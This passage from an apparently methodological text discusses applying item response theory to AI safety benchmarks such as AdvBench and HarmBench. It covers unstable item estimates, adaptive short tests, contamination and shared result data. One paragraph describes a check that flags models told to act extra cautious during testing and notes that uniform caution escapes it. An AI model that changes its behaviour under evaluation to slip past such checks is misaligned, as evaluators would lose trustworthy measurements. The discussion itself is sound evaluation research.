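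Testing more than a hundred models does not entirely remove the difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

A team that tries the method anyway should check it by simulation: generate artificial answers from the fitted model, fit the model again to those answers, and see whether it recovers the original values. The formula also assumes that answers are independent once we know the tested model's ability. The fraud suite breaks this assumption because it words each topic five ways, and the five wordings of one topic could look like a separate dimension. It would be better to analyse the 20 topics as units, but that leaves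 very few items.

Using someone else's fitted values is more practical. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released theirs and found that about ten HarmBench items, each chosen based on the previous answers, can estimate a model's full score with less error than ten random ones. A small team could use this to place a new model on an existing scale with little testing. But the items are public, and shortening the test does not remove contamination from the score.

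A check based on the same fitted values can also detect odd patterns in one model's answers, such as refusing difficult items while failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test. The check flagged 80% to 100% of the runs when the caution applied to only some requests, at a false alarm rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% when the caution applied to every request, because a uniformly cautious model looks like one with higher ability. They did not test models trained to evade the check.

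Small teams can make the larger analyses possible by publishing every model's result on every prompt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs such data, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository for them. The fraud suite's team could release results for its private prompts, identifying each prompt by a code number instead of its text. Other researchers could then add results from more models until there are enough to test whether the suite measures one thing.
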